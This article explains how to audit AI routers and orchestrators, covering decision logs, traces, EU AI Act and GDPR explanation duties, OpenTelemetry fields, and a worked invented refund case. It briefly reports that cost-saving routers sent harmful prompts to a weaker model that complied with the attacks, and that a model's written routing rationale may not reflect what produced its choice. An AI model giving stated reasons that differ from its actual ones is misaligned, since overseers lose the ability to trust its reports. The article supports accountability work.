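# Auditing AI Routers and Orchestrators: What Decision Logs Show and What They Leave Unexplained

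## How AI routers work and what they leave behind

An AI router is software that decides which model, agent, tool or person will handle a request. It is part of an orchestration layer, the software that splits a task into steps and assigns each step. For example, a company's support chat may look like a single assistant to the customer but use a cheap language model for simple questions, an expensive one for hard questions, several agents (programs in which a language model completes tasks by calling tools) and a queue of human staff. Each choice among these is a routing decision, and the options available to the router at that moment are its candidate set.

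The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) treats the router as separate from the models it selects among. An auditor should do the same, because a test report on a model doesn't cover any of the choices that sent a particular request to that model.

### Why services route

The usual first reason for using a router is to save money. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, compared the prices of twelve commercial models in March 2023. An input token (a word fragment, the unit by which providers bill) cost 150 times as much with GPT-4 as with the small model GPT-J. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, cited a price gap of more than fifty to one between two models from the same provider. At such ratios, a service that sends every "where is my order?" question to its best model wastes most of what it spends on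 those questions. Smaller models also tend to answer faster.

Routing also helps keep a service available. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on monitoring data from the company's customers, counted nearly 8.4 million rate-limit errors in March 2026. These errors, which occur when a provider rejects a call because the customer has exceeded its allowance, made up almost a third of all failed model calls in the data. A service with a second model in reserve can keep running when this happens. Operators also route requests for safety and legal reasons, since some should go to a stricter model or a person, and some are not allowed to leave a given region.

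Lu, Zhang and colleagues call routing a standard component of language-model services in *Routing Without Embeddings* (September 2026), but counts of how many companies use routers are scarcer. Datadog found that more than 70% of organisations in its data use three or more models. EMARKETER reports in *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* that 81% of chief information officers have three or more model families in testing or production, up from 68% a year earlier. These figures show how common it is to have several models to route between, but not how common routers are, because a company can run five models without a router if each is permanently assigned to one product.

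### How a router reaches its choice

The simplest router is a fixed rule, such as sending any claim above 100 euros to a person. *LLM routing in production*, a post on LogRocket's developer blog, claims that most production routing is conditional logic of this kind, but offers no data. The rule in force and the value that met its condition explain the router's choice, and both can be recorded on one line.

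A trained classifier puts a score where the written condition was. For RouteLLM, Ong and colleagues started from about 80,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous models' answers to their prompt and pick the better one. They added about 120,000 comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge. From data of this kind they trained routers to estimate, for a new query *q*, the probability that an expensive "strong" model would beat a cheap "weak" one. The routing rule is then:

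- strong model if P(strong wins | *q*) ≥ α
- weak model if P(strong wins | *q*) < α

The operator sets the threshold α, and a higher α sends more traffic to the cheap model. Fully explaining a routing decision therefore requires knowing both the threshold and what in the text raised or lowered the score. A person chose the threshold and can defend it, but nobody recorded what affected the score.

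That missing part can differ from what the operator believes. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested three of the RouteLLM routers on problems easy enough that the weak model answers them as well as the strong one. Routers that tracked difficulty would have sent these to the weak model. On easy programming exercises from the site LeetCode, all three sent at least 99.8% to the strong model, GPT-4o, compared with 51% for a router that chose at random. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the routers react to the category of a query and send anything that looks like code to the strong model. Not all routers do this. Two commercial routers on Amazon's Bedrock platform sent only 24% and 7% of the same exercises to their stronger model. An operator who explains a choice with "the router judged this query to be hard" may be wrong about how the router works, even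 if it was built to judge difficulty.

An embedding-based router turns the request into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then uses each model's results on nearby requests to choose a model. In UniRoute, one of the systems in Moslem and Kelleher's survey, the designers sort sample queries into clusters and measure every model's error rate in each cluster. A new request goes to the model with the lowest error rate in the nearest cluster, after an adjustment for price. An operator can easily list the cluster and the models' error rates there as the reason for a choice. It is harder to explain why the request landed in that cluster, because the individual numbers in an embedding usually have no readable meaning. Embedding-based routers also overlap with trained classifiers, since many classifiers take an embedding as their input.

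According to *LLM Router* (2026), most learned routers use only the query or its embedding, so they choose a model before any answer exists. A cascade instead tries a cheap model first, checks its answer and escalates if the answer looks weak. In FrugalGPT's worked example, the task is to tell from a financial headline which way the gold price is moving. GPT-J answers first, and a small scoring model rates the answer's reliability from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.96, the cascade accepts the answer. Otherwise it tries a second model, J1-L, and accepts that answer if it scores above 0.37. If neither answer is accepted, the query goes to GPT-4. Chen and colleagues report that this arrangement cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate.

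To explain an escalation in a cascade, an auditor would want the rejected drafts and their scores, because the decision was based on them. The auditor would also need to know how the thresholds were set. An optimiser chose 0.96 and 0.37 to get the most accuracy from a budget of one fifth of GPT-4's cost, and a different budget might have reversed the decision on the same draft with the same score. Some cascades skip the scoring model and ask the cheap model how sure it is. Moslem and Kelleher cite experiments in which this self-reported confidence poorly matched correctness.

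A language model can also do the routing itself. Arch-Router, another system in the survey, gives a small language model a set of written policies, such as sending legal summaries to one model and code to another, and has it pick the policy that fits the query. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience*, built a router that chooses between a plain model call and a full agent. They ran both on 87 sample questions and stored the answers and the time each took, without marking which answers were right. For a new query, the router retrieves similar cases from this store, and a language model works through a written rubric before naming its choice. In these systems, the reason for a choice would consist of the policies or rubric, any retrieved cases, and whatever in them led the model to that choice. The model may also write a paragraph of reasoning, but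 this stated reason may not match what produced the choice.

Capacity fallback does not depend on what the request contains. Schmalbach (2026), in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, collected examples from providers' documentation. OpenAI may downgrade requests from its Priority tier to its Standard tier when a customer's traffic rises too fast. OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, can pass a request to another model when the first is down, has hit its rate limit or refuses to reply on content-moderation grounds. The reason for a fallback is an event, identified by an error code and a time. Two identical requests sent a minute apart can take different routes, and their wording will not explain the difference.

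A safety classifier scores requests for risk and diverts risky ones to a stricter model, a refusal or a person. The reason for a diversion would include the risk category, the score and the threshold. Outsiders should not expect to see all of these, and Schmalbach himself argues that providers should keep thresholds private where publishing them would help people get around them. Routers built only to reduce cost can work against safety. When Kassem and colleagues tested three RouteLLM routers on harmful prompts, the routers sent 96%, 92% and 52% of them to the weaker model, which complied with every attack the researchers tried on it.

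Real systems mix these designs. Moslem and Kelleher describe a typical pipeline as a cheap first choice, a check on the answer and a rule for escalation. A router can also choose again in the middle of a task. In *AI agents are changing how companies choose*, Shivam describes NeMo Switchyard, an NVIDIA router that can react to tool results and errors. In his example, a small model writes a code change, the agent runs the tests, and the router switches back to the stronger model if the tests fail in a messy way. An explanation of that second choice has to include what happened earlier in the run.

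A router may still choose badly, so the claim that it picked the best model for a request needs its own evidence. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) cites benchmark work in which many recent routers, some of them commercial, failed to beat a simple baseline reliably. On the four benchmarks Lu and colleagues used, always picking the best single model gave an average score of 73.5%, and the strongest embedding-based router reached 76.4%.

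### What the records contain

An invented retailer handles refund claims through three routing decisions. In Decision 1, a language model picks a specialist agent for refunds, deliveries or warranties. In Decision 2, a trained classifier with a threshold picks a small or a large model for that agent. The chosen model reads the claim and drafts a ruling. In Decision 3, a fixed rule based on the amount claimed determines whether the draft goes out as an automatic ruling or waits for a human reviewer. Claim 4417, also invented, arrived as a short message in Polish. It went to the refund agent, the small model and an automatic ruling, and the customer received a refusal.

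The retailer keeps a decision log, a stored record with one entry for each routing decision. It also keeps traces. A trace links the records of all the steps taken for one request, and the record of a single step is a span. Spans typically hold a name, a duration and an outcome, plus whatever else the engineers attach. OpenTelemetry, a standard for such records, defines fields for the model requested and the model that responded, as Schmalbach notes. The trace for claim 4417 might look like this:

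| Span | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Decision 1: choose agent | 0.40 s | refund agent |
| Decision 2: choose model | 0.02 s | small model |
| Draft ruling | 1.90 s | refuse |
| Decision 3: automatic or human | 0.01 s | automatic |
| Send message | 0.10 s | delivered |

Every step ran without an error, so no alarm would go off. Then the customer complains, and someone has to explain the refusal.

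Decision 3, the choice between an automatic ruling and a reviewer, is easy to explain. An engineer can see in the code that claims up to 100 euros get an automatic ruling and check that this one was for 38 euros. This identifies the rule that applied, though not why the retailer set the limit at 100 euros. tianpan.co's blog post *Your Agent's Audit Log Records Everything Except the Reason* explains that in deterministic software, the path through the code is also the justification for the result.

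Decision 2, the choice of model, looks just as simple in the code. The program computes a score and compares it with a threshold, say 0.50. If the score was 0.31, the code shows the engineer that 0.31 is less than 0.50, but not why the score was 0.31. The score comes from a text encoder, and Lu and colleagues put even the smaller encoders in existing routers at roughly 100 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. None of these parameters is labeled "short message" or "Polish", for example. No part of the encoder's computation writes a span, so the trace doesn't show how it weighed the input.

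The tianpan.co post makes the same argument about language models in general. It gives no data, and it goes a little too far in treating the weighing as lost once the response ends. If the retailer kept the message and the exact version of the classifier, it can compute the 0.31 again, but it still won't know what in the message produced that number.

That gap matters for claim 4417 because several explanations fit the trace equally well, and the retailer would have to fix a different thing in each case. The message was short, and the classifier may score short messages as easy. It was also in Polish, and the classifier's training data would contain very little Polish if it resembled RouteLLM's, where 81% of the conversations were in English and 3.1% were in Chinese, the next most common language. Moslem and Kelleher warn that routing to small models to save money can give speakers of underrepresented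 languages worse answers, even if no single decision was intended to do so. Or the language may have made no difference, and the classifier may send nearly every refund claim to the small model, much as the RouteLLM routers sent nearly every coding exercise to the large one.

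## Deciding which "why" the audit must answer

The question "why did claim 4417 go to the small model?" has several true answers. An engineer might name the threshold, a manager might say that small models are cheaper, and the customer might want to know whether writing in Polish made the difference. An auditor who doesn't decide which question the audit must answer can collect accurate answers to the wrong one. Splitting the "why" into five questions before opening the log helps prevent this. The table gives answers to all five for Decision 2, the retailer's choice between a small and a large model. All its details are invented.

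| Question | Answer for Decision 2 | Evidence | Who usually asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the router choose? | The small model, over the large one | Decision log or trace | Engineer, customer |
| Which rule applied? | Large model at a score of 0.50 or more; this score was 0.31 | The settings in force when the claim arrived | Engineer, regulator |
| What was the causal reason? | Unknown: perhaps the message's length, its language, or nothing particular to this claim | New runs of the same classifier on altered versions of the message | Engineer, customer, regulator, court |
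| What was the stated reason? | None, because the classifier writes no text | Any text that the system wrote or the retailer sent | Customer, court |
| What was the design reason? | The retailer wanted to spend less on easy claims | Approval records, test results, the people who set the threshold | Regulator, court |

The easiest mistake is to give the applied rule as the causal reason. "The score was below the threshold" is true of every claim that went to the small model, so it doesn't explain what was different about this one. Auditors can also get the applied rule itself wrong, because settings change. Suppose the retailer lowered the threshold to 0.30 a week after refusing the claim. An engineer who reads today's settings would conclude that a claim that scored 0.31 should have gone to the large model, and would start looking for a fault that never existed.

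The other two decisions have different gaps. For Decision 3, the choice between an automatic ruling and a human reviewer, the applied rule is also the causal reason, but the design reason is missing. The 100-euro limit might reflect the cost of a reviewer's time, or someone might have entered a round number during testing and forgotten about it. Only a dated approval or a person who remembers can settle that. For Decision 1, the language model that picked the refund agent might have written "customer asks for money back" as its reason. The log would be good evidence that the model wrote this, but it would take a separate test to find out whether that reason led to the choice.

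Which "why" the audit must answer also depends on who is asking. The customer behind claim 4417 probably wants to know why the retailer refused the refund, and the route is relevant to her only if the large model or a reviewer would have ruled differently. An engineer needs the causal reason to know what to repair. A regulator looking into discrimination needs the causal reason across many claims, and would also ask whether the retailer tested the classifier in Polish before relying on it. A court may want all five answers, each supported by a document or a witness.

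In an article on AI in business software, TechTarget distinguishes an audit trail from a "decision trail". An audit trail shows what happened, when, and who approved it. A decision trail adds the evidence available at the time, the rule or policy that applied, what the human reviewer saw, and who owned the final decision. A retailer with a decision trail could fill in most of the table, and the named owner could supply the design reason. The causal reason would still be missing, and TechTarget says that documenting every internal calculation isn't the goal.

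### What operators must log

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires logs from "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, exam grading and assessing people's creditworthiness, and Annex I covers products with their own safety laws. Refund claims are on neither list, so the Act's logging duties wouldn't apply to the invented retailer, though they would apply to a bank that used the same three routing decisions to handle personal loan applications.

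Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically while it operates. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, lists three purposes for these logs: capturing events that could indicate a new risk or a significant modification, allowing the provider to monitor the system after release, and allowing the deployer to monitor its use. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Articles 19 and 26(6) of the Act as adopted in 2024 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

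The bank could keep a complete log and still be unable to explain a routing decision. Suppose it records the time, the classifier's version, the score, the threshold and the chosen model for every application. It can then notice a sudden jump in applications going to the small model, check that the approved version of the router was running, and show a regulator which model drafted a particular refusal. Article 12 is meant to support these uses. But if an applicant asks why the classifier gave her application a score of 0.31, the bank can't answer from the log.

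Two draft standards fill in the detail of the logging duty. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out capabilities, requirements and an information model for "logging of events in AI systems" (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*). The European one, prEN 18229-1, covers logging by organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service (CEN, *AI trustworthiness framework*). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that neither was final in early June 2026. The international standard had reached the final-draft stage, and the European one had reached enquiry, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. CEN plans to publish its standard on 30 May 2027. Once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

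Both drafts concern events. CEN defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. For a router, that would include a claim that should have gone to a reviewer but didn't. For Article 12, CEN defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if a regulator or the provider can use it to verify that the system ran as the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The bank's log entry, which records the approved classifier, the score of 0.31 and the small model, would be enough for that, even though it doesn't show what in the application led to the score.

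The drafts help somewhat with reasons. CEN notes that events can support an analysis of causal chains, which could link a fallback early in a run to a failure several steps later. VDE reports that under the ISO/IEC draft, as it stood in December 2025, log entries should link to the system's design decisions, which would help someone looking for a design reason. The draft also has systems record errors, retries, fallbacks and escalations, so an auditor could expect a log that follows it to explain a capacity fallback fully. But neither VDE's list nor CEN's definitions call for an explanation of a classifier's score.

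### The right to an explanation, and when it starts

The AI Act deals with explanations separately, in Article 86, which is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. It covers people affected by a decision that a deployer bases on output from an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system", along with the main elements of the decision.

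A bank could describe the role of its AI system by saying that one model drafted the refusal and a fixed rule released it without human review. It would also have to say why its router picked that model if that choice was a main element of the decision, but Article 86 doesn't define that term. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. An applicant who learns only that a score was 0.31 has little basis for a challenge. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide for the explanation.

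The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed duties that were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, with one small exception, and includes Articles 12, 19 and 26(6), which are in Sections 2 and 3.

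The amending law did not postpone Article 86 with them. The consolidated text behind the European Commission's *Article 86* places it in Chapter IX, which keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026 under the amended wording reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Read literally, the Act has given people a right to an explanation since August 2026 from deployers who have no duty under it to keep logs until December 2027.

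It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A deployer could therefore argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before 2 December 2027. The deployer could also cite the amended Article 111(2). For a system already in service when the high-risk rules start, the Act will apply to its operators only if its design changes significantly from then on, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An applicant could reply that the legislators postponed three named sections but not Article 86, which refers to Annex III directly. The deployer's reading seems to fit the text better, particularly for systems already in service, but a court may have to settle the question.

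That exemption may not cover operators of routed systems for long, because they often add models and retrain classifiers. After December 2027, they would have to ask whether each such change to the design was significant.

Regulators can act without waiting for an individual to complain. The European Union's amending law lets the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, order operators to provide access to their systems, explain them, and retain data and documents. With some exceptions, this power covers systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group develops both the model and the system, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most others. The AI Office could use the power to ask for a design reason, such as who approved a threshold and on what evidence. It can also fine an operator for giving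 incorrect or misleading information in response to a request.

### Explaining what a company actually did

Data-protection law has no list of high-risk uses, so it can apply to decisions that the AI Act leaves out. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what this phrase means.

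*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a customer identified as CK. A mobile operator had refused her a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. When she asked how the company had reached her score, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in October 2019 that this explanation didn't let her understand the score. The company gave her no further information, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough.

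CK went to court again, and the Vienna judges appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data that the company had processed about her
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

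The Court of Justice of the European Union put less weight on the formula. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough on its own. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. As datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reads the ruling, general principles aren't enough either, and the information must relate to the individual case. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that a detailed account of every step also fails, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. If the result a company computed differs from the one it told the customer, it must explain the one it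 computed.

This is close to a demand for the causal reason. "Equal weighting", like "the score was below 0.50", described the rule without helping CK understand her own case. The words "actually applied" exclude a reason that sounds right but played no part in the result. The suggestion about changed data describes a counterfactual test, in which someone alters the input and checks whether the outcome changes. The press release contains no demand for the design reason, so CK could learn how the company's scoring worked in her case without learning why anyone had built it that way.

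The ruling also limits trade secrecy claims, which operators may want to make about thresholds and routing prompts. A company that considers the information secret must submit it to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't permit a law like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever a trade secret was involved.

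CK's case also shows the risk of deleting logs too early. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice. A company that deleted its logs after the AI Act's minimum of six months would no longer have had them to explain its decision. The expert's list of comparison scores alone spans a year. An operator that expects disputes should keep its routing records for longer than six months, within data-protection law's limits on storing personal data.

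Lenders in the United States have had a comparable duty for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or say how to obtain them. Regulation B expressly rejects as insufficient a statement that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Such statements only restate the rule the lender applied. A lender whose router sent an application to a stricter model couldn't satisfy the duty by reporting the route, because the applicant still wouldn't know what had counted against her.

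The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how this duty applies to lenders that use complex algorithms. It withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. An auditor should base a finding on Regulation B itself and check a circular's current status before citing it.

### Whether a routing choice is part of the decision

The case concerned a credit score produced by Dun & Bradstreet's system and did not involve a router, so the retailer has to work out from the Court's reasoning whether Decision 2 is part of the procedure "actually applied" to claim 4417.

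Before that, it has to establish whether the GDPR right applies. The refusal must have been solely automated, and Decision 3 made it so. If the claim had been for 138 euros, a person would have reviewed the draft, and the customer might have had no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The effect on her must also have been significant. Thirty-eight euros is not much money, but CK's contract cost only 10 euros a month. A court might still treat a refused refund as less serious than a poor credit rating, which other companies may also rely on.

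An earlier judgment might extend the customer's rights to the router's score, but the comparison is weak. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it when deciding about a contract. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment builds on SCHUFA. Like a credit score, the 0.31 that the classifier gave claim 4417 was passed on for another component to act on. But a credit score assesses the person, and a company draws on it when deciding whether to refuse her. The 0.31 determined who would draft the ruling on the claim and did not measure whether the claim was justified. The model that made the ruling was not given the score.

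A better argument starts from the Court's requirement that a company explain how it used a person's data to reach the result. The classifier used the customer's message, which is personal data, to pick the model. If the large model would have granted the refund, something in her message helped cause the refusal, and an explanation that left out the router would misdescribe what happened. If both models would have refused, the routing made no difference to her, and describing it would only add to the length the Court warned against.

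What the retailer owes this customer may therefore depend on how the large model would have ruled, which the trace doesn't show. The retailer can find out by giving the claim to the large model now, if it kept the full claim and can still run the version in service that day.

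## What to record at each routing decision

Like the text of a claim, the conditions behind a routing decision are lost unless someone stores them in time. A provider may be short of capacity for ten minutes, and an engineer may change a threshold twice in a week, so the orchestration layer has to record conditions like these when the router chooses.

With the following fields, an engineer could reconstruct a single routing decision:

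| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Input as the router saw it | What exactly did the router work from? |
| Candidate set | Which options could it have chosen? |
| Scores | How did it rate the request or each option? |
| Threshold | What score would have changed the choice? |
| Propensity | How likely was the router to pick this option? |
| Router version | Which classifier, prompt or code made the choice? |
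| Configuration version | Which rules, prices and limits were in force? |
| Load and availability | Was any option down, slow or over its rate limit? |
| Option requested and option used | Did the option that the router picked also do the work? |
| Parent decision | Which earlier choice led to this one? |
| Time | When did the router choose? |

Some of these fields are easy to fill with the wrong value. For example, the retailer's ticket system may hold the customer's whole email, while the classifier received only the first 200 characters. An engineer who later runs the classifier on the whole email may get a score other than 0.31 and look for a fault in the classifier. The record should contain the text that reached the router, after any trimming, translation or added instructions.

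Version numbers only help if the retailer keeps the versions they refer to. If it deletes each old classifier when it installs a new one, nobody can still run the "classifier 7" named in the log.

Propensity, the probability that a router makes a given choice, matters when the router chooses partly at random. A strict threshold sends every claim that scores 0.31 to the small model, so the propensity of that choice is 1. If the retailer sent a random 5% of low-scoring claims to the large model to compare results, the small model's propensity would be 0.95. Auditors can use propensities to estimate how a different router would have performed, but only if the log records the values in effect at the time.

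The parent decision shows the order of events more reliably than the timestamp, because clocks on different machines can easily differ by more than the 0.02 seconds that Decision 2 took.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

Many operators base their records on OpenTelemetry, whose "semantic conventions" for generative AI standardize the names and meanings of fields so that one company's monitoring tool can read another's traces. Besides the requested and responding models, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for an agent's name, version and description, and for settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a blog post from the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, also lists operations for running a workflow, making a plan and executing a tool.

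A trace can follow OpenTelemetry's conventions and still lack a field the auditor needs. The conventions rank fields from required to opt-in, and the field for the model that responded is only "recommended". A later version of the OpenTelemetry page separates agents that run inside the calling program from those that run elsewhere, and its span for the first kind has a field for the requested model but none for the model that responded. An auditor who wants to know whether a different model responded would have to check the spans for the individual model calls.

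OpenTelemetry requires the provider's name but cautions that it is based on the information available to the recording software and may differ from the actual provider. For example, many companies' models accept calls written for OpenAI's interface, so a program could record OpenAI as the provider of another company's model. The model names and server address may help identify the system that answered.

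None of the agent fields records the options a router rejected, their scores or the reason for the choice. The closest is an opt-in list of the tools available to an agent, which shows the options for a tool choice but not why the agent selected one. OpenTelemetry recommends leaving the list off by default because it can be large.

A router that is a language model may leave a fuller record. Decision 1, the choice of specialist agent, is a model call and can have its own span. If the retailer opts in to storing messages, the prompt in that span would list the agents, and the output would include any reason the model wrote. Decision 2 has no such text, and the conventions have no field for a router's score or threshold.

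They do have an event for evaluation results, which Wang describes as a standard place for a score, a label and an explanation. A cascade could reasonably use it to record how it rated a cheap model's draft, since the event is meant for judgements about responses. The 0.31 wouldn't fit, because the classifier rated a request before any response existed.

Operators can add their own fields to the standard ones. TrueFoundry, for instance, records both and lists cost in dollars among the concepts with no standard equivalent. Auditors should therefore ask for an operator's custom fields too, since any routing scores are likely to be there.

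The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang reports that on 21 August the new repository still listed them as "Development" and had no official release. The main page's old address now shows only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, so an auditor working from a saved copy may be using outdated definitions.

According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and every release since has changed something in the generative AI section. OpenTelemetry told the makers of existing recording software not to switch to newer names by default. One company can therefore have both names in its traces, and a search for one name will miss the services that use the other.

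Even with a finished convention, someone would still have to write the code that fills in the fields. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions and Weaver* (November 2026) explains that this takes substantial engineering time for each new framework. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

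### A log that keeps the rejected options

Bernstein, an open-source orchestrator, keeps a separate log of its routing decisions. According to Bernstein's *Decision log*, the software appends one line to a file for each decision. The line records the chosen option with its score, and the alternatives with a score and a reason for each. It also includes a confidence value between 0 and 1, a readable rationale, the policies that fired, in order, and the parent decision's identifier.

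This covers much of what OpenTelemetry leaves out, but the format has no dedicated fields for the threshold, the propensity, the versions of the router and its configuration, the load, or the model that finally handled the request. An operator could put all of these in a free-form field for inputs, but the format doesn't require it. Confidence can't substitute for propensity, because a router can report a confidence of 0.6 and still make the same choice every time it sees the same request.

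An auditor would also have to check whether the log is complete. Bernstein caps the list of alternatives so that a bug that explores 10,000 candidates can't fill the disk, but the option in dispute could be among those cut. If a machine crashes while writing a line, the software that reads the log skips the broken entry, which may be the decision that someone investigating the crash most wants to see. Operators can also switch the log off, so an empty file may mean either that the router made no decisions or that logging was off. Comparing the number of log entries with the number of model calls in the traces would reveal many of these gaps.

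### Claim 4417 logged three ways

The retailer could have logged Decision 2, its choice between the small and the large model, in any of these ways. All values are invented.

```
MODEL NAME ONLY
model: small

REQUESTED AND USED MODEL
requested: small    used: small    fallback: no

FULL RECORD
decision: 4417-2    parent: 4417-1    time: 2026-09-14 10:32:07
input: complete text as sent to the classifier
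candidates: small, large    available: small, large    load: normal
score: 0.31    threshold: 0.50    propensity: 1.00
router: classifier 7    configuration: 23
requested: small    used: small    fallback: no
```

If the log records just the model's name, it can rule out only that the large model drafted the refusal, and only if "model" means the model that ran rather than the one the router requested. The table covers nine other possible explanations for why the claim went to the small model.

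| Possible explanation | Model name only | Requested and used model | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router picked the large model, which was unavailable | Open | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| The large model was not in the candidate set | Open | Open | Ruled out |
| Someone had changed the threshold by mistake | Open | Open | Ruled out |
| An old version of the classifier was still running | Open | Open | Ruled out |
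| A random test sent the claim to the small model | Open | Open | Ruled out |
| The classifier received a cut-off or garbled message | Open | Open | Ruled out |
| The message scored low because it was short | Open | Open | Open |
| The message scored low because it was in Polish | Open | Open | Open |
| The classifier scores nearly every refund claim low | Open | Open | Open |

A log that records both the requested model and the model that answered also needs a fallback field. Some software handles a failed call by sending a new request to another model. If the router picked a large model and the software fell back to a small one, the new request would name the small model, and the two names in the log would match even though the router had picked the large one.

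To rule out the faults in the middle of the table, an engineer has to check that the recorded threshold of 0.50 matches the approved setting, confirm that classifier 7 is the approved version, and read the stored message. These checks take minutes and require the full record.

The last three explanations remain possible because they concern how the classifier arrived at 0.31. A single record can't distinguish between them, but a month of full records can help test one. If half of all refund claims scored above 0.50, the classifier does not send nearly all of them to the small model. The same records might show that Polish claims score lower than others on average. That would be a reason for concern but not proof that the language matters, because Polish customers might also write shorter messages. To separate the effect of language from that of length, the retailer would have to rerun the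 classifier on altered messages.

### When the rationale was written

A text field labelled "rationale" is more or less useful to an auditor depending on when the text was written and whether the router used it, even though the field seems to answer the auditor's question directly.

Suppose the model in Decision 1 wrote "customer asks for money back" as its reason for choosing an agent. Language models generate each word based on the words before it, so this written reason could have influenced the choice only if it came before the agent's name. Even then, it might not have determined the choice. If the name came first, the model may still have reasoned beforehand in text that the log doesn't contain. An auditor can check the order in the prompt's output format or in a few stored outputs.

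A program can also fill in a template, such as "score 0.31 is below threshold 0.50, small model selected". This sentence only repeats the logged fields, so it is as accurate as they are. A template can mislead if it includes an interpretation of the score. If the program writes "simple request" beside every score below 0.50, it presents an untested belief about the classifier as a fact about the claim. The routers that Kassem and colleagues tested would have produced false labels of this kind, because they sent easy coding exercises to the strong model.

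Some systems have a language model write the rationale afterwards from the log entry. For claim 4417, such a model would have the short message and the low score but not the classifier's computation, and it might write that the claim looked straightforward. The log would then present this as an established reason, although it is only one of the explanations in the table that have not been ruled out.

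Bernstein's documentation calls its rationale a "human-readable summary" but doesn't specify when the software writes it. Switching the log off leaves the routing unchanged, so the router evidently doesn't rely on the stored entry. The text could still come from the same code that weighs the options, or from a later step. An auditor of such a system should read the code that writes the field. Operators could make this unnecessary by recording the rationale's origin in its own field.

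### Storing the input or only its hash

The input is the most useful field for later tests and the most sensitive. OpenTelemetry warns that stored messages are likely to contain personal data and makes recording them opt-in. Wang advises operators to decide, before turning on content recording, what to filter, how long to keep the recorded content and who may retrieve it.

One compromise is to store a hash, a short string computed from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, and even an extra space changes it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose logging hashes and redacted summaries, with links to fuller internal logs under stricter access controls. For each live request, the small open-source library they built to demonstrate their design stores hashes of the request and response, the response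 time and, optionally, a short preview.

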